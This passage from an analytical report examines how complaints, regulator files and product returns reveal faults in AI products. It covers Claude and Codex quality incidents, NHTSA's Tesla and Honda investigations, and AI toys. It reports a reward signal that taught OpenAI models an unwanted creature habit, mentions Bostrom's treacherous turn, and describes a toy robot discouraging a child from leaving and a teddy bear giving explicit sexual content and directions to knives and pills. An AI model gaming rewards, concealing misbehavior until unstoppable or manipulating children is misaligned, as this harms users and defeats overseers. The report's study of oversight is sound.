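The delay arose because neither users nor Anthropic could easily tell a fault from an ordinary bad answer, not because failures were too rare. Even at first, the routing error affected requests at 8,000 times the failure rate in the example above, although many of those requests probably still got a decent answer. Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as calling the result "a confusing mix of reports". When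 complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about. A user who posts on Reddit that Claude has become stupid adds to the number of complaints but doesn't give the engineers a specific answer to inspect. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) describes complaints ranging from general remarks like this to detailed bug reports. In a September 9 update to its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports, which had helped it isolate the faults.

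Anthropic had some reason to be skeptical at first. When it confirmed part of the problem in late August, Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, called the case notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Users had made similar complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year earlier, and Anthropic said in a statement Willison reproduced that its initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that it had not changed the model. A vendor that hears every few months that its model has got worse, and usually finds nothing, will set *k* high and so be late to recognize a real problem.

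### Later investigations

In spring 2026, Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make answers faster | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
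| An instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The first change was deliberate. Anthropic had told users about it, and spent part of the 34 days trying to make the setting clearer before accepting that they wanted the old default back. The second was a bug that made Claude forgetful and repetitive. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments kept the company's own staff from seeing it. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. The third change had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic discovered the damage by removing lines from the model's instructions one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic found this problem quickly partly because its engineers were already looking for faults.

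As in 2025, Anthropic said that it had at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and that its internal use and evaluations had not reproduced the problems. This time its public response also angered users. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Suggesting this was risky because the company depends on the same users for evidence. Anthropic later said that the fixes were possible because of people who had used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples.

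Sometimes an investigation finds no single fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, responded to weeks of complaints in autumn 2025. Neither the staff's own use nor the main product figures showed anything obviously wrong. The team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had run it, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. It found several small problems, including a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. It also found that the agent sometimes deleted and re-created a file it couldn't edit, which could cause trouble if interrupted halfway.

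The Codex team also used customers' departures as evidence. It trained statistical models to predict whether users would keep using Codex from one hour to the next, based on details such as the software version and the hardware. The results gave some support to the team's test finding that older machines performed slightly worse, and the team removed those machines. A vendor with millions of sessions and detailed records can sometimes trace lost revenue to a cause, though Hanson's critic was right that companies find this hard.

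The 2026 case closest to misaligned behavior comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include them. The word "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, but this didn't look especially alarming.

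OpenAI investigated again when GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more. It found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all answers but 66.7 percent of those mentioning goblins, about 27 times its share. Dai and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for complaints, although OpenAI counted words in the answers. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had caused the habit, because it tended to score answers higher if they contained a creature. The habit had then spread to answers given with the personality switched off.

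OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, about four months after it first saw the pattern. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it in Codex. The models had learned to pursue something that neither OpenAI nor most users wanted, and the fault outlasted several updates. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count. If the same kind of reward had taught the models to agree with users slightly too often, OpenAI couldn't have searched for a single word to find it.

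### When delay matters most

A late correction matters less if the vendor can undo the harm. A customer who paid for a worse version of Claude can get a refund or, as in April 2026, a fresh usage allowance. Nobody can undo a death, and deleted files or money sent to a stranger are sometimes unrecoverable. For such harms, the number of failures before the alarm, *k*/*r*, matters more than the number of days. If the vendor needs 50 reports to recognize a pattern and 5 percent of deaths are reported, 1,000 people would die first. Even if the vendor acted on the first report, 20 people would typically have died by then.

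Customer complaints can miss even deaths. Of the 9,266 complaints that NHTSA received about GM's recalled models, only three mentioned a death, whereas about 90 of GM's own reports on those models did. Drivers who die can't file complaints, and their families may go to a lawyer or the manufacturer instead. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that when NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems in 2011, the Cobalt ranked 15th by owners' complaints but fourth by the deaths and second by the injuries that manufacturers had reported.

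Delay also does more harm when a failure affects many people at once. In the earlier example, the chatbot harms another 1,000 users each day the vendor spends finding and fixing the fault after the alarm. The robots cause one more failure every five days, so their maker can reasonably spend a month on a careful repair.

Vendors can put fewer people at risk by giving an update to a small share of users first. Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts after the faults of spring 2026. But a small trial produces few reports. If the chatbot's vendor tries an update on 1 percent of its traffic for a week, it can expect 50 reports only if the fault occurs at least once in about 70,000 messages. A one-in-a-million fault would produce three or four reports and probably go unnoticed. For the robot maker, the same trial would involve 100 robots and 14,000 tasks, so the fault would have to occur about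 once in 14 tasks to produce 50 reports.

A gradual rollout also depends on the first users running into the fault before everyone else does. A fault that depends on the date would affect all users on the same day, long after the trial had ended. The same is true of the treacherous turn Bostrom described, in which a system behaves well until people can no longer stop it.

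## Driver assistance: what owner complaints revealed and missed

Driver assistance probably has the best public record of complaints of any AI product. NHTSA publishes the complaints it receives from car owners and its reasons for opening or closing each investigation. Most of the faults are malfunctions and design flaws rather than misaligned behavior, but the records still show what owners notice, whom they tell and how often they blame the wrong thing.

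### From complaint to investigation

An owner first fills in NHTSA's questionnaire. If the agency's screeners see a pattern in owners' answers, its defects office can open a preliminary evaluation and send the maker an information request, a letter with copies of the complaints and a long list of questions. In *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), NHTSA asked Honda for the complaints it had received itself, dealers' reports, lawsuits, warranty claims, test results and braking records from individual cars. The law requires a maker to answer, and a late or incomplete answer can cost it up to $27,168 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $136 million.

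If the evidence points to a safety defect, NHTSA moves to an engineering analysis, a more thorough study. The agency must take this step before it can demand a recall, according to Fox 5 DC's *US probing 295K Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking*. A maker can also recall its cars without waiting for a demand, as Tesla did over Autopilot in 2023.

Anyone can also petition NHTSA to investigate. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) explains that the agency reviews the evidence and may also consider its resources, its priorities and its chances in court. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis were speeding in school zones, with links to three videos. It opened a review 16 days later, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). So *k*, the number of reports needed to get someone's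 attention, can be as low as one, but NHTSA uses such a review only to decide whether to grant the petition.

### Cars that brake for nothing

In 2021, owners of new Teslas began telling NHTSA that their cars braked on the highway with nothing in front of them. Many called this "phantom braking". The car typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, until the driver pressed the accelerator. This often happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints over nine months and an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The closing file, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists only 314 complaints as of the day the investigation opened. It doesn't explain the difference, but staff may have removed complaints that turned out to concern something else.

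The complaints seem to reflect a real change in the product. In mid-2021 Tesla switched these cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data matched the timing. The agency dates the trend in complaints to November 2021, and it opened an investigation within about eight months of the change. For GM's ignition switch, almost 11 years passed between the first complaint and the recall. Phantom braking is much easier to report than the ignition defect, since drivers feel it at once and usually know that cruise control was on.

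Publicity then brought in more complaints. When NHTSA first wrote to Tesla about the problem, in May 2022, the agency had 758 complaints, more than twice as many as in February. In its closing file, NHTSA linked surges in complaints to an earlier Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and news stories.

A second investigation shows this effect more clearly. Also in February 2022, NHTSA began to examine Honda's CR-V and Accord, whose collision-avoidance system sometimes braked when there was nothing to avoid. Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Investigates 1.7 Million Hondas for Random Braking* (2022) reports 278 complaints at that point. By April 2024 there were 1,294, and NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists the reference number of each.

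NHTSA appears to number all complaints in one sequence, in the order they arrive. The numbers on the Honda list span almost 600,000, but about 170 fall within a run of 1,250. That run starts just above the highest complaint number in Tesla's opening file of February 16, 2022, so those complaints probably arrived in the days when the Honda investigation was in the news. About one in seven of all complaints to NHTSA in that run concerned the brakes of these two Hondas. The cars are very unlikely to have become that much worse in a week, so the news probably prompted most of these complaints.

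The two investigations drew similar numbers of complaints, but NHTSA closed one and upgraded the other. It knew of no crashes caused by the Teslas' braking, and in June 2026 it closed that case without a recall, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case did not mean that no defect existed. For the Hondas, reports from all sources included 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries, and NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. Far fewer reports can be enough for an upgrade when people get hurt. According to Electrek, the agency also upgraded an investigation into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software performs in glare and fog, based on nine crashes, one of them fatal.

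### How much more the maker hears

Outsiders rarely learn how many complaints a carmaker has received unless someone leaks its files, as happened to Tesla in 2023, or NHTSA discloses the number in an investigation. NHTSA's closing file on phantom braking lists 1,182 reports to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, nearly 22 times as many.

The two figures add up to 26,913, but NHTSA gives a total of 25,900 because, according to a footnote to the table, it removed duplicates. So 1,013 of NHTSA's own 1,182 complaints were also in Tesla's count. NHTSA's information requests include copies of the complaints it has received, so this overlap doesn't mean that 1,013 owners complained twice. If Tesla counted those copies, about 24,700 of its reports came by other routes, and the ratio is closer to 21 to 1.

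The 25,900 reports may come from only 3,547 cars. NHTSA lists that number in the table's "Other" column, and a note describes it as a count of unique vehicle identification numbers. The file doesn't specify which reports the count covers, but if it covers all of them, each car accounts for about seven reports on average. That is plausible, since owners said that the braking often recurred within a single drive. NHTSA's usual instructions also lead to high counts. In letters to Honda in 2024 and Tesla in 2025, it told the companies to count every incident separately, and to count multiple reports of the same incident separately as well.

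The gap between the maker's and the regulator's figures is much smaller when counting cars instead of reports. In the last column of this table, each complaint to NHTSA is counted as a different car, so the true shares may be lower.

| Cars under investigation for unexpected braking | Reports to NHTSA | Reports to the maker | Different cars in all reports | Share of those cars that NHTSA had heard about |
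|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 1,182 | 25,731 | 3,547 | At most 33 percent |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 106 | 412 | 475 | At most 22 percent |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 | Not published | 2,876 | At most 45 percent |

NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) gives the figures for the Insight and Passport, and CBT News gives the total for the CR-V and Accord. The regulator heard about between a fifth and a little under half of the Hondas whose owners complained to anyone, but it received less than 5 percent of the reports about Tesla's braking. All these figures leave out owners who told nobody.

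Counting reports and counting cars are useful for different purposes. Seven reports from one car help an engineer who wants to know when the braking happens. They are weaker evidence of how many cars have the fault, and they would distort the results of a statistical test like Dai and colleagues', which assumes that reports are independent. An AI vendor can likewise count complaints or the users who made them.

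### Did the braking stop?

Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. NHTSA's closing file lists 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may explain this decline, but complaints can also fall without failures becoming less frequent.

The size of the decline depends on the starting point. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 758 by early May 2022, so it received about 660 in four months. The 45 complaints in all of 2024 were more than 90 percent below that, but those four months included the news about the investigation. Compared with the 99 complaints of 2021, before most of the publicity, complaints had fallen by only a little more than half in 2024 and by about 80 percent in 2025. The decline per car would be larger, because Tesla was still selling these models in 2021.

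Complaints more than doubled between February and May 2022, just as the updates reached the cars, so anyone who judged the updates by that spring's complaints would have decided that they had failed. But some of those complaints may have described braking from before the updates. An analyst can check this by sorting the complaints by incident date. In its letters, NHTSA asks for both that date and the date of the report.

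Even a steady decline over four years could have other causes. Owners who had already complained had little reason to complain again. Others may have stopped using cruise control, learned to keep a foot near the accelerator, or sold the car. To rule these out, NHTSA would need the number of false braking events per mile driven with the system on, which the cars' records might supply. In 2022 and again in 2024, it asked Tesla for data on field incidents, but the closing file does not include that rate.

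The braking probably did become rarer. The decline is large from either starting point, it lasted, and Tesla had made changes meant to reduce the braking. But the complaints can't show whether its frequency fell by half or by 95 percent. NHTSA could close the case without knowing this because it also relied on the absence of crashes.

### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

While Tesla owners were complaining about phantom braking, NHTSA was investigating a much more dangerous problem with the company's cars. Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road at all times. The agency suspected that Autopilot made drivers pay less attention. NHTSA opened its original investigation after crashes involving emergency crews.

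*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarizes NHTSA's review of 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. The agency set aside 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data, another driver being at fault, or Autopilot having been off. At least 13 of the remaining 467 crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) uses video and vehicle logs to work out what drivers could have seen before they crashed. This was measurable in 109 head-on impacts with a vehicle, person or obstacle. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In a larger set of 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks that they were paying attention.

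The sources for the 467 crashes include only 12 complaints from owners, compared with 259 reports from Tesla and 421 from mandatory crash reports or the media. One crash could appear in several sources. Owners filed 1,182 complaints about braking that caused no crashes, and this contrast suggests that they report what annoys them but not what makes them overconfident.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the 12 are only the complaints in which NHTSA verified that Autopilot was on, whereas the 1,182 include everyone who alleged unexpected braking. There were also far fewer crashes to report than braking events. Twelve complaints about 467 crashes is a reporting rate of 2.6 percent. NHTSA received at most 4.6 percent of the known reports of phantom braking, and Tesla's customers must have experienced many more such events without telling anyone. Per event, owners may have been at least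 as likely to report an Autopilot crash to the agency as to report phantom braking.

Drivers can also fail to complain for reasons unrelated to overconfidence. Some of the drivers had died, though families or other people sometimes complain in such cases, since two of the 12 complaints concerned fatal crashes. A survivor who had been looking at a phone would have to admit it in writing, possibly while facing a lawsuit, and might not blame the car.

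The inference is right about the time before the crash. Someone who looks away for ten seconds while Autopilot steers usually arrives safely and has no reason to complain. The next time, that driver may look away for longer. The flaw, like a chatbot's flattery, is therefore a kind of misbehavior that pleases the user. Drivers would be more likely to complain if the car reminded them too often to watch the road, so a maker that acted only on complaints might weaken the warnings.

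NHTSA found the flaw by comparing cars, which few owners can do. Its staff tested competitors' systems and asked the manufacturers how they kept drivers attentive. They concluded that Tesla was an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that would do a lot of the driving. If a Tesla driver adjusted the steering by hand, the automatic steering switched off, whereas the other systems they tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. NHTSA thought that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust.

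On December 12, 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars and promised more effective warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another review to find out whether the remedy worked.

Tesla's own crash data also had gaps. Its cars mostly report a crash when an airbag or a similar device goes off, and NHTSA estimates that only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police set off an airbag. The agency found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed. Most of the other makers it questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so they may have known even less. A simple count of reported crashes would make the best-informed company look the most dangerous, and NHTSA avoided ranking makers that way.

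### Red lights and wrong lanes

Owners do report dangerous behavior when they can see it. Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), makes turns and drives through intersections but still needs a driver's supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations, such as running red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming cars. The investigation covers nearly 2.9 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025).

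NHTSA had connected 58 incidents to the problem by then, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and hit another vehicle. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 44 owner complaints, so customers supplied most of the early evidence, unlike in the Autopilot investigation. By December 3, when NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency had 62 complaints, 14 mandatory crash reports and four media reports.

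Owners' complaints about FSD running red lights weaken the idea that people report only annoyances. People also report dangerous behavior if they see it happen and understand that it is wrong. A driver who is watching the road can hardly miss a red light, and has good reason to be angry when the car drives through it. But a driver could use Autopilot for years without noticing its weak checks on attention, which were more dangerous than phantom braking. Xinhua also mentions owners who said that Tesla had neither fixed nor acknowledged the traffic-light problem, which may be why they turned to the regulator.

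Sixty-two complaints about 2.9 million vehicles are a poor measure of how often FSD breaks the law. Many owners may seldom use it, and some of the first reports came from a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, according to EVMagz. A cluster like that makes a fault easier to recognize and reproduce, but it could also make a local problem look general. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD on and off each month. For each alleged crash, it also requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the software had detected and what the driver did.

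Tesla had trouble finding the relevant complaints in its own files. A week before its answers were due on January 19, 2026, it told NHTSA that a search for words people might use to describe a traffic violation had returned many unrelated records. In a memo on the request, NHTSA (2026) recorded that a person still had to read 8,313 of them, and that Tesla could get through about 300 a day. The single NHTSA employee who screened all vehicle complaints in 2014 got through slightly more each day, although Tesla's staff presumably read more carefully. If nobody sorts complaints when they arrive, a company can need weeks to assemble evidence of a pattern from records it already has.

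NHTSA moved the deadline for these records to February 23. Tesla then asked for more time, and the agency gave it until March 9 to deliver crash data, including video (Electrek, 2026). On March 4, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until April 13 to answer another question, about changes to the software. The agency doesn't appear to have upgraded or closed the investigation since, and Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still described the cars as under investigation in September.

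### Blaming the wrong cause

Hundreds of owners can agree about what their cars did and still be mistaken. In December 2019, Brian Sparks petitioned NHTSA to recall Teslas for sudden unintended acceleration. He cited owners who said their cars had surged forward by themselves, mostly in parking lots and driveways. Sparks was an investor who stood to gain if Tesla's share price fell, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims*. But the complaints came from other people. NHTSA's *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2021) counts 246 of them, 232 that he cited and 14 that the agency added.

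NHTSA reviewed 217 crashes and had recordings from the car for 118. It found that the drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. In 97 percent of the unintended-acceleration crashes it analyzed, the driver had pushed the accelerator at least 85 percent of the way down, and in 90 percent the driver hadn't braked at all. About half the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car.

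One woman said her Model 3 had slowed to a halt in front of her house and was waiting for the garage door to open when it shot forward into a stone wall. Video from the car shows it never stopped and the garage door stayed closed. The car's log shows the accelerator going from 0 to 88 percent in about a second. She may well have believed her account, since people who press the wrong pedal think they are braking.

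NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021. The agency's evidence is strong but doesn't cover every complaint, because it had no recordings for 99 of the 217 crashes. Some reports from Model 3s showed acceleration with the wrong sign, so a car gaining speed appeared to be slowing down. Tesla later corrected the software that produced those reports. The agency also checked the design of the pedal, which has two independent sensors, and found no fault that could explain the crashes.

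A few of the complaints had other causes. Sparks had cited a parked car that moved with nobody in it as proof that drivers weren't always to blame. The log showed no power going to the motors, and NHTSA concluded that the car had most likely slid down a snowy driveway. Another car, with cruise control on, stopped behind a vehicle at a red light, then moved unexpectedly and crashed. NHTSA set this complaint aside as unrelated to sudden acceleration. It did concern driver assistance, though, and anyone studying that subject could have missed it among 200 complaints about pedals.

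A second petition, which NHTSA received in March 2023, argued that a car's design may make drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. In many electric cars, lifting a foot off the accelerator also slows the car, so the driver mostly uses one pedal. The petitioner thought this led people to confuse the pedals, and wanted Tesla to make drivers use the brake to come to a full stop. NHTSA denied the petition on March 18, 2026. According to its *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026), one-pedal driving is common in electric cars from most makers, only a handful of collisions might fit the theory, and there was no evidence that the proposed change would have prevented them. NHTSA had accepted a similar argument in the Autopilot case, that the car's design led to inattentive driving, because it had hundreds of crashes and a clear difference between Tesla and its competitors.

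Two fatal crashes in 2026 show how important a car's records are for working out what role driver assistance played. In June, a Tesla hit a house in Harris County, Texas, and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators later found he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software was not at fault. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Tesla ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on, according to Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026).

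Carmakers can be wrong about the cause too. Many CR-V and Accord owners who complained about sudden braking said that Honda's dealers could not reproduce it or told them it was normal. Honda suggested to NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. An owner who accepted that explanation would have had no reason to complain again.

In July 2026, more than four years after NHTSA opened its investigation, Honda announced a "product update" for 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs. Blank (2026) wrote in a memo to dealers, *Product Update*, that "software programming issues" in the driver-assistance system could cause unexpected deceleration. The remedy is new software, and American Honda allows technicians 18 minutes to install it (*Product Update*, 2026).

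## Consumer robots and AI toys: what returns reveal

Honda's dealers often couldn't reproduce the sudden braking that owners described. Electronics companies also can't reproduce a fault in most of the gadgets customers return, a result they call "no fault found". Few people can return a car because they dislike its software, but buyers can usually return a robot vacuum or talking toy for that reason, at least in the first few weeks.

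### What comes back with the box

A return gives the vendor a date, an order number and usually a reason picked from a short menu. It also costs the vendor money, so someone there probably tracks the total. Sometimes the product comes back with its internal records intact. A robot vacuum's records could show where it drove and which commands it received, much as Tesla's logs showed NHTSA that drivers had pressed the accelerator. But an owner who cares about privacy may reset the robot before sending it back, which can erase this evidence.

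A menu of return reasons is unlikely to include an option for a robot that frightened a child. The parent would have to choose something like "defective" or "not as described", as would a buyer whose robot had a flat battery. The buyer often deals with a shop rather than the maker, and a shop that gives a refund and resells the robot may tell the maker very little. If a parent returns an AI toy to a shop because of something it said, the shop has to tell the toymaker, and the toymaker has to tell the company that trained the language model, before anyone can correct the model.

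Return windows also close before most buyers would see a rare fault. If a home robot did something dangerous at random, once every 1,000 days of use on average, about 3 percent of buyers would see it happen within a 30-day return window. If they all kept the robot for five years, 84 percent would see it, most of them far too late for a simple refund. They might still have a warranty, but they would have to persuade the maker that the robot was faulty.

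Many customers decide whether to return a product well before the return window closes. Chain Store Age's *This is why so many non-defective consumer electronics products are returned* describes a survey in which 65 percent of respondents said they decide early on to return electronics that work. They blamed frustration or confusion while unpacking, installing or first using the product. TechSee, the company behind the survey, sells remote customer support, so it had an interest in that answer. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, returns mostly reflect customers' first few hours with a product.

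### No fault found

The usual figure for "no fault found" comes from the consulting firm Accenture. It found that 68 percent of returned gadgets worked properly, 27 percent were returned because the customer had changed their mind, and only 5 percent had malfunctioned (The Register, 2008). HotHardware's *Study Finds Most Returned CE Devices Not Broken* reports that customers returned between 11 and 20 percent of consumer electronics.

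A later Accenture study, described in Channel Insider's *Consumer Electronics Industry Faces a Projected $17 Billion Product Returns Bill*, again gives 68 and 27 percent. Two separate samples would be unlikely to match exactly, so the later study may have reused the earlier numbers. TechSee (2019) still quoted the 68 percent figure more than a decade after it first appeared. That figure is a rough one for products such as phones and cameras, and it predates talking toys with language models.

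"No fault found" means only that the product passed a test against the retailer's or manufacturer's specifications. Claimlane's *No Fault Found Warranty Claims* points out that the category includes intermittent problems that didn't recur during the test. Misbehavior by an AI product will often be intermittent. The robot that threw away its owner's medicine would probably tidy a test room without a mistake, and the technician would find no fault.

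The total number of returns might not reveal dangerous robots, even if every owner of one returned it. Suppose a maker sells 10,000 robots and 15 percent come back, which is near the middle of Accenture's range. By Accenture's percentages, about 1,020 of those 1,500 would test as working. If ten more owners returned robots that had done something dangerous, the total would rise by less than 1 percent, while chance alone would typically change it by about 36 robots. To find the ten, someone would have to read the customers' comments, provided the return form allowed them.

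The maker may have a legal duty to look for them. It has a more obvious financial reason to reduce returns, since Accenture calculated that a typical large manufacturer could save $21 million a year by cutting its no-fault cases by 1 percent. The sensible way to do that is to write clearer instructions and answer customers' calls, which would reduce returns whether or not the robots were dangerous.

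### The Humane AI Pin

The best-known case of customers returning an AI product is the AI Pin, a $699 screenless device worn on clothing and used to talk to language models. Its maker, Humane, hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year. By August 2024 it had sold about 10,000, and customers had returned about 3,000 of them, according to leaked sales documents described in Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell*. Between May and August, customers returned more pins than Humane sold.

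Returns could outpace sales in early summer without nearly every buyer wanting a refund, because many people who returned a pin then would have bought it in the spring, when the product was new and sales were higher. By Engadget's figures, three in ten pins were returned overall. MacRumors' *Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales* (2024) mentions $1 million in returns against $9 million in sales. At full price, $1 million would cover only about 1,430 pins, or one in seven of those sold. The two outlets' figures may cover different dates or count refunds differently. A return rate of three in ten is very high, while one in seven is ordinary for electronics, according to Accenture.

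According to Fortune (2025), reviewers said the pin did not work. The YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed". The published sales figures don't give buyers' reasons for returning it. Most buyers probably agreed with the reviewers, but some may have read the reviews and returned the pin after hardly using it. News coverage can therefore influence returns, as it can complaints to NHTSA.

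In June 2024 Humane also told owners to stop using the pin's charging case because its battery could catch fire. The company discovered the hazard while investigating one customer's report of trouble with charging, rather than through returns.

### Dull toys and dangerous ones

Customers seem to return AI toys mostly because they find them boring, though sellers have disclosed little. In Yicai Global's *China’s Booming AI Toy Industry Faces Shakeout Soon, Experts Predict*, the owner of one shop on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, said that return rates for AI toys started as high as 40 percent and later fell below 20 percent. Customers complained online that the toys repeated stories and lacked the advertised long-term memory. An investor quoted by zhangxinyue (2025) said that buyers found such toys too expensive or not "smart" enough.

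The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). It could fully test only three, because the fourth, a $97 plastic robot called Robot MINI, couldn't stay online. The toy that disturbed the testers most, a teddy bear, worked well. Any buyer of Robot MINI would notice its fault within an hour and want a refund, but a robot that can't connect is unlikely to tell a child anything harmful.

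Fixing the fault that makes customers return a toy can make the toy less safe. Murray and colleagues found that Miko 3, a small robot for children aged 5 to 10, mostly forgot each remark before the next. They noted that this might make the robot less engaging but also left fewer ways for unsuitable subjects to come up. A maker that adds memory to prevent returns also has to make its safeguards work in long conversations, which is much harder.

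A toy can also discourage returns by being good company. When a tester told Miko 3, "I need to leave you now", it answered, "Oh, no. I really enjoy being with you." When testers said they wanted to play with their friends, it sometimes started a music video. The testers couldn't tell whether the toy's maker had intended this to keep children from leaving. If it had, the behavior is misaligned only when judged by the family's intent rather than the maker's.

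In a poll by Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, 56 percent of parents said they did not want AI toys to serve as companions. But a parent whose child already loves one of these toys as a friend has to take it away to get a refund.

### Kumma

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, a Singapore company. In 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model. Murray and colleagues found that in short conversations it tended to say a little about an unsuitable subject and then suggest something more fun. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex in explicit detail and brought up sexual subjects that the testers hadn't mentioned. It also told them where to find knives, pills and matches.

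OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards can become less reliable in longer conversations. Since the bear could avoid the subject in a short chat, its behavior in a long one looks more like misalignment than a lack of ability, although a safety filter that weakens over time could also count as a malfunction.

Murray and colleagues don't say whether any parents had already complained, and some may have written to FoloToy privately. But parents had little chance to notice a problem. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring the child's experience, but the testers found that it gave parents no information about how a child used the bear. None of the three toys they tested could alert a parent when a conversation became worrying. To notice, a parent would have had to stay within earshot for more than ten minutes, and one who tested the bear with a few awkward questions would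 probably have been reassured. The child, who heard the whole conversation, might not have known that anything was wrong.

Parents may also have had little to report. The testers thought a child was unlikely to use the word that led to one of the explicit conversations. Parents can complain only about what a toy has said in their own home, not about everything testers could get it to say. Their silence could mean that no child ever heard such things, or that children heard them and their parents didn't notice.

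If a parent had returned the bear, a technician would probably have found a working battery, microphone and speaker, asked the bear a question or two, and recorded no fault. The model ran on a server, not in the bear, and the technician might not have known which model the family had selected.

Conversation transcripts would have helped, and one of the other toys provided them. The app for Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model, gave parents a full transcript of every conversation, which they could read and attach to a complaint. The drawback is that Curio keeps the transcripts of a child's conversations for 90 days unless the parents delete them. Less detailed records can mislead. For example, Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for more than an hour.

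### After the report

Within days of PIRG's report, OpenAI, which had supplied the model, suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit. The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) noted that by November 27, about two weeks after the report, the bear was on sale again at the same price, with a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore, a writer for Futurism, that a week seemed "on the short side" for a safety review.

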